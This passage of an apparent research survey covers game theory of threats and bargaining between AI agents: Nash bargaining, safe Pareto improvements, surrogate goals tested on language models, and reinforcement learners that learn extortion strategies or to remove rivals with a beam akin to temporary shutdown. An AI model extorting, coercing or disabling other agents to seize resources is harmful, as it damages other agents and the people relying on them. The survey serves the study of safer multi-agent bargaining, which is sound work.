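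Conitzer and Oesterheld also describe disarmament, in which players take turns giving up options and each checks that the other has done so before taking the next step. Two agents could reduce their powers to restrict each other this way, provided neither would gain by stopping partway. Such a sequence doesn't always exist, and finding out whether it does can require an impractical amount of computation.

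### The effects of being predictable

An agent may be able to predict another by running a copy of it, even without understanding its code. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) shows that this can benefit both agents. In the paper's main example, Alice can entrust $100,000 to an AI system from a company called Bobble. If the system cooperates, Alice and Bobble split a profit of $50,000. If it defects, Bobble takes the whole $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects the system to defect, so she keeps her money.

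Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the system first, and the system can't tell whether it is in a simulation. In the new equilibrium, Bobble makes it defect only 7% of the time. Alice simulates it five times in six and otherwise trusts it without checking. She gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. Some risk of defection remains because Alice would stop paying for simulations if the system never defected.

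In other games, simulation allows the simulated player to make a threat. Kovařík and colleagues give this example, in which only Row can simulate:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Bottom | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Column does better with left whatever Row does, so Row plays bottom and gets 2 while Column gets 1. If Row always simulates Column before choosing, Column can choose right and know that Row will see it. Row then does better with top, and gets 1 while Column gets 2. Column has in effect made a compellent threat to stick with right, which is credible because Row sees what Column will do and has to respond to it.

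Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulator always chooses its best reply, so in their model the simulator cannot make empty threats. They also show that simulation can harm both players when cooperation depends on the simulated player's privacy. In the game above, simulation harms only Row, which would be better off if Column knew that Row could not simulate it.

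## Who gains from a threat

A credible threat to restrict defectors can raise each database agent's payoff from 1 to 3. If only A has the power to restrict, the same threat can give A 5 and B 0. Many divisions lie between these two, and which one the agents reach depends on how they bargain. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended Nash's earlier theory of bargaining to cases where the players can threaten each other.

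### Bargaining from the breakdown outcome

*Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) explains Nash's method for two players who can pay each other in a common currency. Each player first declares what it will do if talks fail, and these declarations determine the breakdown outcome. The players then choose the actions that earn them the most in total and split the gain over the breakdown outcome equally.

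If neither database agent can restrict the other, both declare that they will defect, and each would get 1 if cooperation broke down. Mutual cooperation earns 6 in total, 4 more than the combined 2 from breakdown. They split this gain equally, so each ends up with 3.

Now suppose only A can restrict the other agent. A declares that it will defect and restrict B if they fail to agree, which would give A 0 and B −3. Cooperating earns them 9 more in total, and each again takes half of that gain. Both therefore cooperate and B transfers 1.5 to A, which leaves A with 4.5 and B with 1.5.

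Let s be the largest joint payoff, and let x and y be what A and B get if bargaining breaks down. A then receives x + (s − x − y)/2 = (s + x − y)/2. Since s is fixed, only the difference between the breakdown payoffs matters. A chooses its threat to maximize x − y and B chooses its own to minimize it, so they are playing a zero-sum game. If t is the value of that game, A receives (s + t)/2 and B receives (s − t)/2.

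Without restrictions, t is 0, because each agent does best in the zero-sum game by defecting. If only A can restrict the other agent, t rises by 3, because a restriction lowers B's payoff by 4 and A's by 1.

| Who can restrict | Harm to the target | Breakdown outcome | t | Bargain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | none | 1, 1 | 0 | 3, 3 |
| Both | 4 | −4, −4 | 0 | 3, 3 |
| Only A | 4 | 0, −3 | 3 | 4.5, 1.5 |
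| Only A | 6 | 0, −5 | 5 | 5.5, 0.5 |

Two equal powers to restrict cancel out in the bargain, but they make a failure of the talks much worse for both agents.

In Nash's method, A's own loss from restricting B weakens A's position, because B can hold out too and the loss A would suffer at breakdown gives it a reason to settle for less. If restricting B hurt A as much as it hurt B, the threat would gain A nothing. Schelling's point that a threat can work even if it would hurt its maker more than its target assumes a different kind of bargaining, in which the target can only accept or refuse a demand. In that position, B would accept anything better than −3, so A could demand almost 9.

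Kohlberg and Neyman illustrate the effect of this cost with a game in which Row can wipe out both players' payoffs:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 5 | 2, 4 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The ordinary equilibrium is (1, 5), because Row has nothing to gain from playing bottom. Under Nash's method, s is 6 and t is 0, so Column transfers 2 to Row and each player gets 3. If Row loses 1 in the bottom-left outcome, t falls to −1 and Row gets 2.5 instead of 3.

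Row benefits from a threat that it would not want to carry out. Nash ignores this problem by treating declared threats as binding. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, apply similar reasoning to repeated games in which players can sign contracts. They find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in Nash's one-off game.

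### Extortion depends on the baseline

Whether A's threat benefits B depends on the baseline. The table compares the bargain, which gives A 4.5 and B 1.5, with three baselines.

| Baseline | Baseline payoffs | Change for A | Change for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carries out its threat | 0, −3 | +4.5 | +4.5 |
| Mutual defection | 1, 1 | +3.5 | +0.5 |
| A bargain without threats | 3, 3 | +1.5 | −1.5 |

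Under the first baseline, a robbery would also count as a Pareto improvement. Compared with mutual defection, the bargain is a Pareto improvement as long as B gets at least 1, which requires (6 − t)/2 ≥ 1, or t ≤ 4. If restricting B lowers A's payoff by 1, the harm to B can be at most 5. With a harm of 6, B gets 0.5, less than the 1 it would get from mutual defection.

However, Nash's method assumes that the agents can make binding agreements, including agreements about payments. Such agents don't need a threat to escape mutual defection, since they can agree to cooperate and get 3 each. Under that assumption, the third baseline is the right one and A's threat is extortion at any t above 0. The joint payoff is 6 whatever the threats are, so threats can only move payoff from one agent to the other.

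A threat creates value only if the agents cannot bind themselves to cooperate. Mutual defection is then the right baseline, and a threat that leads both agents to cooperate without a side payment benefits both. So the more easily agents can make enforceable promises, the harder it is to justify a threat on the grounds that both gain.

The payoffs also leave out who has a right to what. In one of Kohlberg and Neyman's examples, an official can approve or refuse a private project, and this power is worth half the project's profit. A landowner whose site the project needed could claim the same half. Most people would call the payment to the official a bribe and the payment to the landowner a price. Likewise, if A owned the database and B were a guest, we would naturally take B's payoff without access as the baseline, and A's demand would look more like a fee.

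### One agent with power over many

With more than two agents, some may side with the one making the threat. Kohlberg and Neyman extend Nash's method by having every possible group of agents act as one player against everyone else. The two sides play a zero-sum game for the difference between their total payoffs, and the value of this game is the group's threat power. To find an agent's share, they average the threat power of all groups of a given size that include the agent, then average those averages over all sizes.

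This rule is provably the only one that satisfies five axioms. The players share the largest total available, and interchangeable players get equal shares. A player that affects nobody and earns nothing gets nothing. If the players take part in two unrelated games, each player's overall share is the sum of its shares in the two games. The new axiom, balanced threats, requires that everyone get 0 if every group, including the group of all players, has a threat power of 0.

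The working paper *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) applies the rule to a case that fits shutdown well. Four agents earn 1 each unless the first reduces everyone's payoff to 0. The first agent has a threat power of 0 alone or with one partner. With two partners it is 3 − 1 = 2, and with all three it is 4. The first agent's share is the average of 0, 0, 2 and 4, which is 1.5, and each of the others gets about 0.83. As the number of agents grows, the first agent's share approaches a quarter of the total.

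The share changes a great deal if two agents hold the power. In Kohlberg and Neyman's version, regulators approve an activity, and refusing has the same effect as shutting the other agents down. Two regulators together get about 42% of the output if either can stop everything, but about 8.5% if both must refuse. A designer could therefore greatly reduce what two agents gain from this power by requiring them to use it together.

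Penalties for using the power also help. If a lone regulator faces an expected punishment equal to half the output it destroys by stopping everything, its share falls from 25% to about 6%.

The power to reassign can be worth more than the power to shut down. If an official can license only one of several equally profitable projects, each applicant knows that the official can turn to another. The official gets half the profit with one applicant and 90% with nine. An agent that gives a valuable job to one of nine equally able agents has the same advantage. The advantage shrinks when the projects differ in profit. With two projects worth 10 and 4, the official gets about 5.7, compared with 6.7 if both were worth 10.

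*Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) extends the rule to stochastic games, in which the agents' actions change the situation they face next. Researchers commonly use these games to model several reinforcement learners at once. With a weaker version of the balanced-threats axiom, the rule again gives each agent a unique value in every situation. That value is what the situation is worth to the agent if the players reach the largest total by bargaining, which trained agents may fail to do.

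### Reducing the cost of failed threats

In Nash's method the players always reach a deal, so nobody carries out a threat. Real bargainers may fail to reach a deal because they misjudge each other or hold out too long. Clifton compares carrying out a threat to going to war, because the threatener gives something up to cause the harm and may face retaliation or legal action.

He discusses an example from the political scientist Robert Powell, in which two countries dispute a territory. Suppose the territory is worth 10, the first country would win a war 60% of the time, and each country would lose 2 by fighting. On average, war leaves the first country with 4 and the second with 2. If both trust a simulator that lets the first country win 60% of the time, they can run it once and give the territory to the winner. They then get 6 and 4 on average, because each keeps the same chance of winning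 and avoids the losses from fighting.

A safe Pareto improvement works on a similar principle. It is a change to a game that leaves every player at least as well off, no matter how the original game would have gone. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the concept in 2022. It avoids a common difficulty in comparing games. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) points out that it is hard to say whether Alice and Bob would do better to play Chicken or to receive $5 each, because Chicken has several equilibria.

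*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) states two assumptions behind the guarantee. First, players never choose an action if one of their other actions is better for them whatever the other players do, so removing the worse action does not change how they play. Second, players behave the same way in two games that differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of each player's payoffs.

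Under these assumptions, the players can replace a dangerous game with a "token game". They first agree what they will do for each pair of actions they might write down, and then each writes down an action without taking it. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds side payments to this scheme.

The database agents could use it in the game of Chicken that arises when both can commit to extortion. Each may expect the other to give in, in which case neither will settle for 3. They could still agree on these replacements (the numbers are not Sauerberg and Oesterheld's):

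| Agents that write "commit" | Original payoffs | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1.8, 1.8 |
| Only A | 5, 0 | 5, 1 |
| Only B | 0, 5 | 1, 5 |
| Both | −4, −4 | −2.2, −2.2 |

Every payoff v becomes 0.8v + 1, so the incentives stay the same. No outcome is worse for either agent, and most are better. The agents produce (5, 1) by both cooperating, after which B transfers 2 to A. They produce (−2.2, −2.2) by using a lottery that makes them carry out the mutual restriction about 74% of the time and cooperate otherwise.

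Some of the restriction has to remain. If the agents cooperated whenever both wrote "commit", both would always write it. An agent that had expected the other to give in would then get 3 instead of 5, so it would reject the arrangement.

Without side payments, no token game of this kind would work here. A can get 5 only if B gets 0, and vice versa, so the token game would have to leave both payoffs unchanged. A rule of the form mv + b that does this leaves every payoff unchanged. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested their methods on randomly generated games and found that allowing payments made safe Pareto improvements substantially more common and larger. They also prove that if the players can sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the token outcome, such improvements exist in almost every game where the total payoff can vary.

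For learned agents, the second assumption is less secure than the first. A language model may respond to a game's wording as well as its payoffs, so it could write "commit" in a token game more readily than it would commit in the original.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* also considers the case where all players can credibly reveal what they would have done by default. They can then jointly replace any wasteful outcome with a better one. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, Anthony DiGiovanni and colleagues study a similar arrangement between programs that read each other's code. Each program contains a default program and a list of outcomes that it would accept in place of wasteful ones. The two programs compute what their defaults would do. If both specify the same improvement on that result, they play it. Otherwise, they follow their defaults.

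In one example, two AI assistants have to agree on a meeting time. Of the three possible times, the first gives their principals payoffs of 3 and 1, the second 1 and 3, and the third 1 each. If the assistants choose different times, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Each assistant may insist on its own principal's favourite time because it expects the other to yield. Renegotiation lets them fall back on the third time.

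DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player will prefer some renegotiating program to one that does not renegotiate, provided the player is certain that others will not punish its willingness to renegotiate and prefers to renegotiate when its expected payoff is the same either way. Under similar assumptions, each player can expect at least its lowest payoff among the Pareto-efficient outcomes. This minimum is 1 in the meeting example. It is only 0 in the shared database example without side payments, because the efficient outcomes there include (5, 0) and (0, 5). A payoff of 0 is much better than −4 but still worse than the payoff from mutual defection.

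The weak point is the assumption that agents won't be punished for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider it implausible that a player would respond differently to a program just because it can renegotiate. But training could produce an agent that treats a willingness to renegotiate as a sign that the other side will accept less, and so demands more.

### Surrogate goals

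In a token game, a failed threat must still harm the players themselves, or their incentives would change. But if an owner delegates decisions to an AI agent, the agent can keep the same incentives while the owner loses less when a threat fails. Tobias Baumann proposed such a method in 2017 and called it a "surrogate goal".

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give an example of a surrogate goal. Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob's business is unharmed.

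On the shared database, B's owner could make B respond to a threat by A to throw away 1 unit of its own payoff as it would respond to a threat of restriction. Suppose A defects and makes either threat to get B to cooperate:

| | A's payoff | B's owner, if A threatens restriction | B's owner, if A threatens to waste 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B gives in | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B refuses | 0 | −3 | 1 |

If B gives in 80% of the time, A expects 4 from either threat. B's owner expects −0.6 under the threat of restriction and 0.2 under the substitute. The substitute is therefore a Pareto improvement if the owner already faces A's threats. But the owner would get 1 under mutual defection, so the substitute makes extortion less harmful without preventing it.

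The substitute threat has to be harmless to the agent's owner and as hard for the threatener to carry out as the original threat. The agent has to give in to both equally often, and the threatener has to believe that it will. When no one is threatening it, the agent should ignore the surrogate goal. Otherwise it might waste effort on, for example, stopping people from burning money.

A surrogate goal has some advantages over other defences. A policy of never giving in would make the threatener worse off, so the threatener has a reason to resist it. A fixed payment for peace requires the owner to estimate how likely a threat is and how well it would work. The owner doesn't need this estimate with a surrogate goal, because the agent keeps responding as before.

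### A test with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow a surrogate goal of this kind. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys a listing in the company's directory. In the substitute version, the company threatens to burn the money that spreading the rumours would have cost.

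They compared several ways of producing the behaviour:

- A simple prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trains the model to answer the substitute threat as it would answer the ordinary one.
- A three-step procedure asks the model whether a text contains a threat to burn money, has it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asks it to respond to the rewritten text.
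- A version of the three-step procedure uses a model fine-tuned for the rewriting.

The three-step procedure runs each step in a separate context, so the model that makes the decision doesn't receive the original threat. Otherwise it might infer that burning money would not hurt its user and be less likely to give in.

The researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario to estimate how often a model gave in. Their main measure was the average squared difference between how often the model gave in to the substitute threat and how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one. A score of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points.

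Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step procedure came close, and the simple prompt did much worse. Unlike the simple prompt, the first two methods also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, which did better when trained on its own answers than on those of GPT-4, a stronger model. GPT-3.5 was less suited to the three-step procedure because it refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable results.

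To look for side effects, the researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which a model could prevent money from burning but nobody was making a threat. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by at most 1–5%, depending on the model. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5%, and by more than 10% when the models were not allowed to reason before answering. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9%.

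Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure had little or no effect on scores in general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus's scores much worse, apparently because the model refused more questions, but it did not affect GPT-4's scores.

These results favour the three-step procedure, which came close to fine-tuning on the main measure and had the fewest side effects. They are weaker evidence of how models respond to threats by default, because the researchers gave the models detailed instructions about when to give in. They did so because in early trials some models never gave in, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to serious ones. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so newer ones may follow a simple prompt more reliably.

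The scenarios allowed only two responses, giving in or refusing. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a real target might have other options, such as answering negative advertisements with positive ones. It is unclear what the matching response to a burnt banknote would be. A threat may also involve a third party that the substitute does not affect.

### Would a threatener accept the substitute?

The scenarios specified which threat the model received, so the experiment could not show whether a threatener would choose to burn money. A threatener has reason to doubt that this threat would work. In the database example, once A has switched to the substitute threat, B's owner gets 1 if B refuses and 0 if B gives in. The owner would therefore gain by announcing a surrogate goal and secretly telling B to ignore it. If A suspects this, it will go back to threatening restriction.

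*Promises Made, Promises Kept* makes a similar criticism of schemes that give agents altered goals. Proving that an agent acts on such a goal seems to require detailed knowledge of how it makes decisions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prefer commitments that outsiders can check by watching the players, because courts or concern for reputation can enforce them. A token game meets this standard, but the threatener has to agree to it beforehand, whereas an owner can adopt a surrogate goal without the threatener's agreement.

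The three-step procedure offers a partial answer. Its instructions are short and readable, and the model that decides gets no indication that the threat was a substitute. B's owner could show A the instructions and let A test the agent with both kinds of threat. A would still need evidence that the same system will be running when A makes a real threat.

Even if A believes that B has the surrogate goal, B responds equally to both threats, so A has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making B slightly less likely to give in to ordinary threats. However, a threatener that overlooks the surrogate goal will then meet more refusals and may carry out more ordinary threats.

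Surrogate goals might also invite threats that nobody would otherwise make, because burning money is simple and usually carries less legal risk than harming someone. Suppose that restricting B costs A 1 directly and another 1 in expected penalties. Since A could get 1 from mutual defection, threatening restriction is worthwhile only if B gives in more than a third of the time. If burning money costs A only 1, the threshold for threatening to do that is 20%. An agent that gives in 25% of the time would therefore face threats to burn money, even though threatening to restrict it would not be worthwhile.

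The owner can avoid this by choosing a substitute that costs A 2, which restores the original threshold. To get the cost right, the owner must estimate the penalties and retaliation that A would risk, which are harder to observe than a price. B should respond to the substitute only when the threatener could have carried out the original threat. Otherwise, any agent able to carry out the substitute could extort B, even one with no power to restrict it.

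## How learning agents come to threaten one another

In the arrangements described so far, someone writes the threat into a program, a contract or an instruction. An agent can also learn to make threats if punishing the other agent's defections raises its own reward. This doesn't happen easily, because two agents that each learn only to increase their own reward usually end up defecting.

### Why independent learners defect

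Suppose the two database agents cannot restrict each other and play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, each remembering only the previous round. An agent's policy then consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. A "naive learner" adjusts these probabilities in the direction that would raise its own payoff if the other agent's policy stayed the same.

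Training starts from random policies, so whether B cooperates depends little on what A did. If B cooperates half the time whatever A does, A gets an average of 1.5 by always cooperating and 3 by always defecting. A therefore learns to defect, and so does B.

Reciprocity would change this. If B cooperated 90% of the time after A cooperated and 10% of the time after A defected, A would get 2.7 by always cooperating and 1.4 by always defecting. But B would benefit from such a policy mainly because A would learn to cooperate in response, and a naive learner ignores what the other agent will learn.

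In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017), naive learners played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 and mutual defection gives each −2, while a lone defector gets 0 and its partner −3. Across 50 training runs, they averaged −1.98 a round, close to the payoff for mutual defection.

### Shaping what the other agent learns

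Foerster and colleagues proposed a method called LOLA, in which an agent predicts how the other agent will next adjust its policy and changes its own policy to make that adjustment more favourable to itself. Researchers now call this opponent shaping.

To see how it works, let each policy be a single number, a for A and b for B, and let U and W be the expected payoffs of A and B. A naive A follows ∂U/∂a, the effect of its own policy on its own payoff. A LOLA agent assumes that B will move from b to b + η ∂W/∂b, where η is the size of B's learning step. For small steps, A then follows

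∂U/∂a + η (∂U/∂b)(∂²W/∂a∂b).

The added term multiplies how much A gains when B's policy changes by how much A's policy affects the direction of B's learning.

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, this term pushes A further towards defection. If a and b are A's and B's probabilities of cooperating, the database payoffs give ∂U/∂b = 4 − a and ∂²W/∂a∂b = −1, so the term is negative. B gains 2 by defecting if A cooperates but only 1 if A defects, so A's cooperation makes defection more tempting for B. Shaping can lead to cooperation only if A's policy responds to what B did earlier. A can then cooperate mostly after B has cooperated, which gives B a reason to learn to cooperate.

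Two LOLA agents with a memory of one round averaged a reward of −1.06, close to the −1 they would get from full cooperation. By Foerster and colleagues' measure, they played tit-for-tat 81.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for naive learners. Tit-for-tat answers defection with defection and cooperation with cooperation, so it combines the threat and the promise from A's deterrent threat in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers did not program either response.

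Foerster and colleagues also paired the two kinds of learner. The table shows the average payoff to the agent in the row.

| | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA agent | −1.28 | −1.04 |

When a LOLA agent meets a naive learner, both do better than two naive learners would, but the LOLA agent gains more. An agent does better with LOLA whichever method the other agent uses. A more elaborate version, which assumes that the other agent is also using LOLA, scored only −1.17 against an ordinary LOLA agent. Foerster and colleagues did not settle whether an opponent that searched more widely for weaknesses could exploit LOLA.

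A LOLA agent needs access to the other agent's policy or an estimate of it based on behaviour, and estimates work less well. In the Coin Game, an agent gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. When LOLA agents had access to each other's policies, about 80% of the coins they picked up were their own colour, compared with about 60% when they had to estimate the policies. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour.

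LOLA also assumes that the other agent is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents interact. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return.

Later methods need less information or handle more agents. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes one called Advantage Alignment, which works with more than two agents. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used training to discover a learning rule. After each match, the rule adjusts an agent's policy using only the agent's own payoffs and what it observed during play. In a tournament that included the Prisoner's Dilemma with the database payoffs, the rule scored best both on average across games and when playing against itself.

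The second result is weaker evidence about self-interested agents than it seems. When two copies of the rule met in training, Lee and colleagues credited each with the average of their two payoffs instead of its own payoff. The copies therefore shared a goal during training, which would favour cooperation even without shaping.

### Extorting an agent that adapts

An agent that shapes a learner can do more than make it cooperate. It can also take most of the gains. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player can do this with a fixed strategy, even one that remembers only the last round. Let X be the extorter and Y the other player, let sX and sY be their average payoffs over a long game, and let P be the payoff from mutual defection. The extorter can enforce

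sX − P = χ(sY − P),

where χ (chi) is the extortion factor. In the database game P is 1, so with χ = 3 the extorter gains three units above 1 for every unit that the other player gains. The following strategy has this effect. The extorter's move comes first, and C and D stand for cooperation and defection.

| Previous round | Probability that X cooperates next | Change from X's last move | X's gain over 1, minus three times Y's |
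|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| CD | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| DC | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns show why the relation holds whatever Y does. The third column gives the change in X's probability of cooperating from one round to the next, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. For example, after both cooperate, X's probability of cooperating falls from 1 to 11/13, a change of −4/26. Over a long game X's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling, so these changes must average zero. Each number in the last column is 26 times the change beside it, so the last column also averages zero. This means X's average payoff exceeds 1 by three times as much as Y's does.

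If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average. X then gets 41/11, or about 3.73, and Y gets 21/11, or about 1.91. Both do better than under mutual defection, but Y gets less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. Y can't do better by changing its own strategy, and if it always defects, both get 1.

Press and Dyson conclude that an "evolutionary" player, one that adjusts its strategy to raise its own score, does best to give in. Refusing would reduce Y's payoff by 0.91 and X's by 2.73, so Y might still refuse if it expected X to change its strategy, but it has no such reason if X's strategy is fixed.

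Human players can learn to give in too. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes laboratory experiments in which people played against computer programs. After learning, people cooperated with extortionate programs about as often as with generous ones, and more than half of the extortionate programs ended up with a higher average score than mutual cooperation would have given them. Extortion outperformed generosity when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer.

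If both players use this strategy with χ = 3, each player's gain over 1 must be three times the other's, so both gains must be zero. Neither player cooperates after mutual defection, so once both have defected, they keep defecting. Two extorters can therefore reach cooperation only if at least one changes its strategy.

### From mutual extortion to cooperation

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that learning can turn mutual extortion into cooperation. Their agents are small neural networks that take in the whole history of the current game, so each agent can adapt to its partner during the game. Training also adjusts the networks between games, and through this slower learning an agent can learn to exploit the way its partner adapts within a game.

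Each game lasted 100 rounds. Mutual cooperation gave each agent 1 point, mutual defection gave each 0, and a lone defector got 2 while its partner got −1. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy of five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. The agents had to work out from play alone what kind of partner they had.

Weis and colleagues trained agents with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning method, and with a method of their own. In their method, an agent learns to predict how play will continue, simulates the next 15 rounds and favours actions that lead to higher predicted rewards. They ran the experiment with 10 random seeds, and learners trained by either method came to cooperate with each other.

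The researchers then reproduced the process in three separate steps:

- They trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to recognise its opponent's strategy during a game and adapt to it.
- They froze this agent, so that it could still adapt within a game but no longer changed between games, and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it by exploiting the way it adapted.
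- They trained two of these extorters against each other. Within each game, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and training between games strengthened the change.

These agents responded to pressure from each other, unlike Press and Dyson's extorters, whose strategies were fixed. When one agent made cooperation more rewarding than defection, the other cooperated more.

Two further tests support this explanation. In one, the researchers told each agent at the start of a game whether its partner was another learner or a fixed strategy, and if fixed, which one. In the other, agents trained only against another learner. Both tests ended in mutual defection. The agents didn't need to work out during play what kind of partner they had, so training gave them little reason to adapt within a game, and their partners had no such adaptation to exploit.

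Cooperation in this experiment therefore depended on each agent being vulnerable to extortion. This suggests that training agents to resist extortion could also remove the pressure that led them to cooperate. Partway through training, the agents tried to extort other learners at the start of a game and then cooperated more, but they often defected against fixed strategies that did not reciprocate.

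The third step was less reliable with A2C. In five runs with different random seeds, pairs of extorters first moved towards cooperation, but some later returned to defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training. The A2C extorter had also exploited its frozen partner more successfully, receiving a reward of about 1.25. The extorter trained by the researchers' own method received about 0.9, slightly less than the 1 it would have received from mutual cooperation.

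Weis and colleagues suggest that their approach could scale to large language models, which also adapt to what they have read and train on varied data. But their experiment involved only small networks, two players and two actions. It remains unclear whether the same pressures would work in a larger group, where an agent may not know whose behaviour it is influencing. The game also had a fixed length of 100 rounds. The researchers say this is enough for such small networks to treat the game as endless, but a more capable agent might count the rounds and defect near the end.

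The results also provide little evidence about agents with unequal power. In the closest case, an opponent that could learn between games exploited the frozen agent, which could not. The agents began to cooperate only when both could extort and both could learn. If only one database agent could restrict the other, the pressure might remain one-sided.

### Learning to remove a rival

In these experiments an agent could punish its partner only by defecting. Researchers at DeepMind had already given learning agents a stronger power in 2017. In simple worlds that resembled video games, an agent could fire a beam that removed another from the game for a time, much like a temporary shutdown.

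In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained two independent learners in a game called Gathering. Each agent got 1 point for every apple it collected, and apples grew back after a delay. Agents could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent for a set time. Removal did not directly change either agent's score, but the remaining agent could collect all the apples.

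The agents learned to fire more often when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for longer. Leibo and colleagues analysed the incentives by matching peaceful agents from plentiful worlds with aggressive agents from scarce ones and measuring each pair's payoffs. When the payoffs formed a social dilemma, it was usually a Prisoner's Dilemma. An aggressive agent could remove a peaceful one and take its apples, while two aggressive agents took turns removing each other.

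Removing a rival was therefore a way of defecting in this game, whereas restricting an agent in the shared database was a punishment for defecting. This reverses the effect of patience on cooperation. In the database, a patient agent has more reason to punish, because it values the cooperation that punishment can restore. In Gathering, agents that gave more weight to future rewards also fired more, probably because removing a rival takes time now but brings more apples later. When apples were very plentiful, even patient agents did not learn to attack.

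Larger networks also made agents more aggressive in Gathering, where aiming at a moving rival is harder than collecting apples. In a second game, where two wolves earned more by hunting together, larger networks made them more cooperative because cooperation was the harder skill. Agents that trained on a larger store of past experience were less aggressive in Gathering. Leibo and colleagues explain that extra experience helps an agent more with avoiding the beam than with aiming it.

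### Removal in a larger group

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, put 12 learners in a world where apples grew back faster when other apples were nearby. If the agents picked every apple in an area, none grew back there until the next game. Agents could also fire a beam that removed any agent it hit for 25 of the game's 1,000 steps. A hit brought no direct reward or penalty.

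Training went through three phases. For about the first 900 games, apples were plentiful and agents quickly learned not to use the beam, because they gained nothing from it. They then became so good at harvesting that they destroyed the supply. At the lowest point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they moved at random. After about 1,500 games they began using the beam to remove one another, at first only when apples were very scarce and later when there were more. The harvest recovered and slightly exceeded its original level.

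Removal helped the group because it reduced the number of agents harvesting at any one time. When the researchers disabled the beam, agents often exhausted the apples before the game ended. The recovery did not require any agent to hold back for fear of removal, so the size of the harvest alone does not show that the agents had learned to deter overuse.

When only one of the 12 agents could use the beam, it took over a territory, kept the others out and harvested the apples inside sustainably. The others mostly exhausted the rest of the map and collected fewer apples. When all 12 had the beam, walls that made territories easier to defend increased inequality. On one map, where some areas were more productive than others, the first agent to learn how to defend a territory kept its advantage throughout training.

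The power to remove others eased one social dilemma but created another. Perolat and colleagues also compared groups in which different numbers of agents used the beam. Late in training, an agent did better by using it however many others did, so the equilibrium was for all 12 to use it, but the group as a whole did best when only five did.

### Deterrence or monopoly?

In both experiments, agents learned to remove others mainly to take resources for themselves. In Schelling's terms this is force, because the victim can't avoid it by complying. A rival in Gathering is also dispensable in the sense used for shutdown, even if it has been peaceful.

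The experiments' design made deterrence hard to learn. Each agent chose its action from its current view, without a record of what others had done. In the 12-agent game, all the other agents also looked the same. An agent could fire at a rival in front of it but could not remember which one had taken too many apples and punish it later. By contrast, the LOLA agents and those of Weis and colleagues could base their actions on past moves.

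The defended territory comes closest to deterrence. Other agents could see the agent with the beam and might have learned to stay away, so the beam might have worked partly as a threat. But the agent could also have held the territory by removing each intruder as it arrived. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to measure how often other agents avoided the territory without being hit, and whether they returned once its owner could no longer fire.

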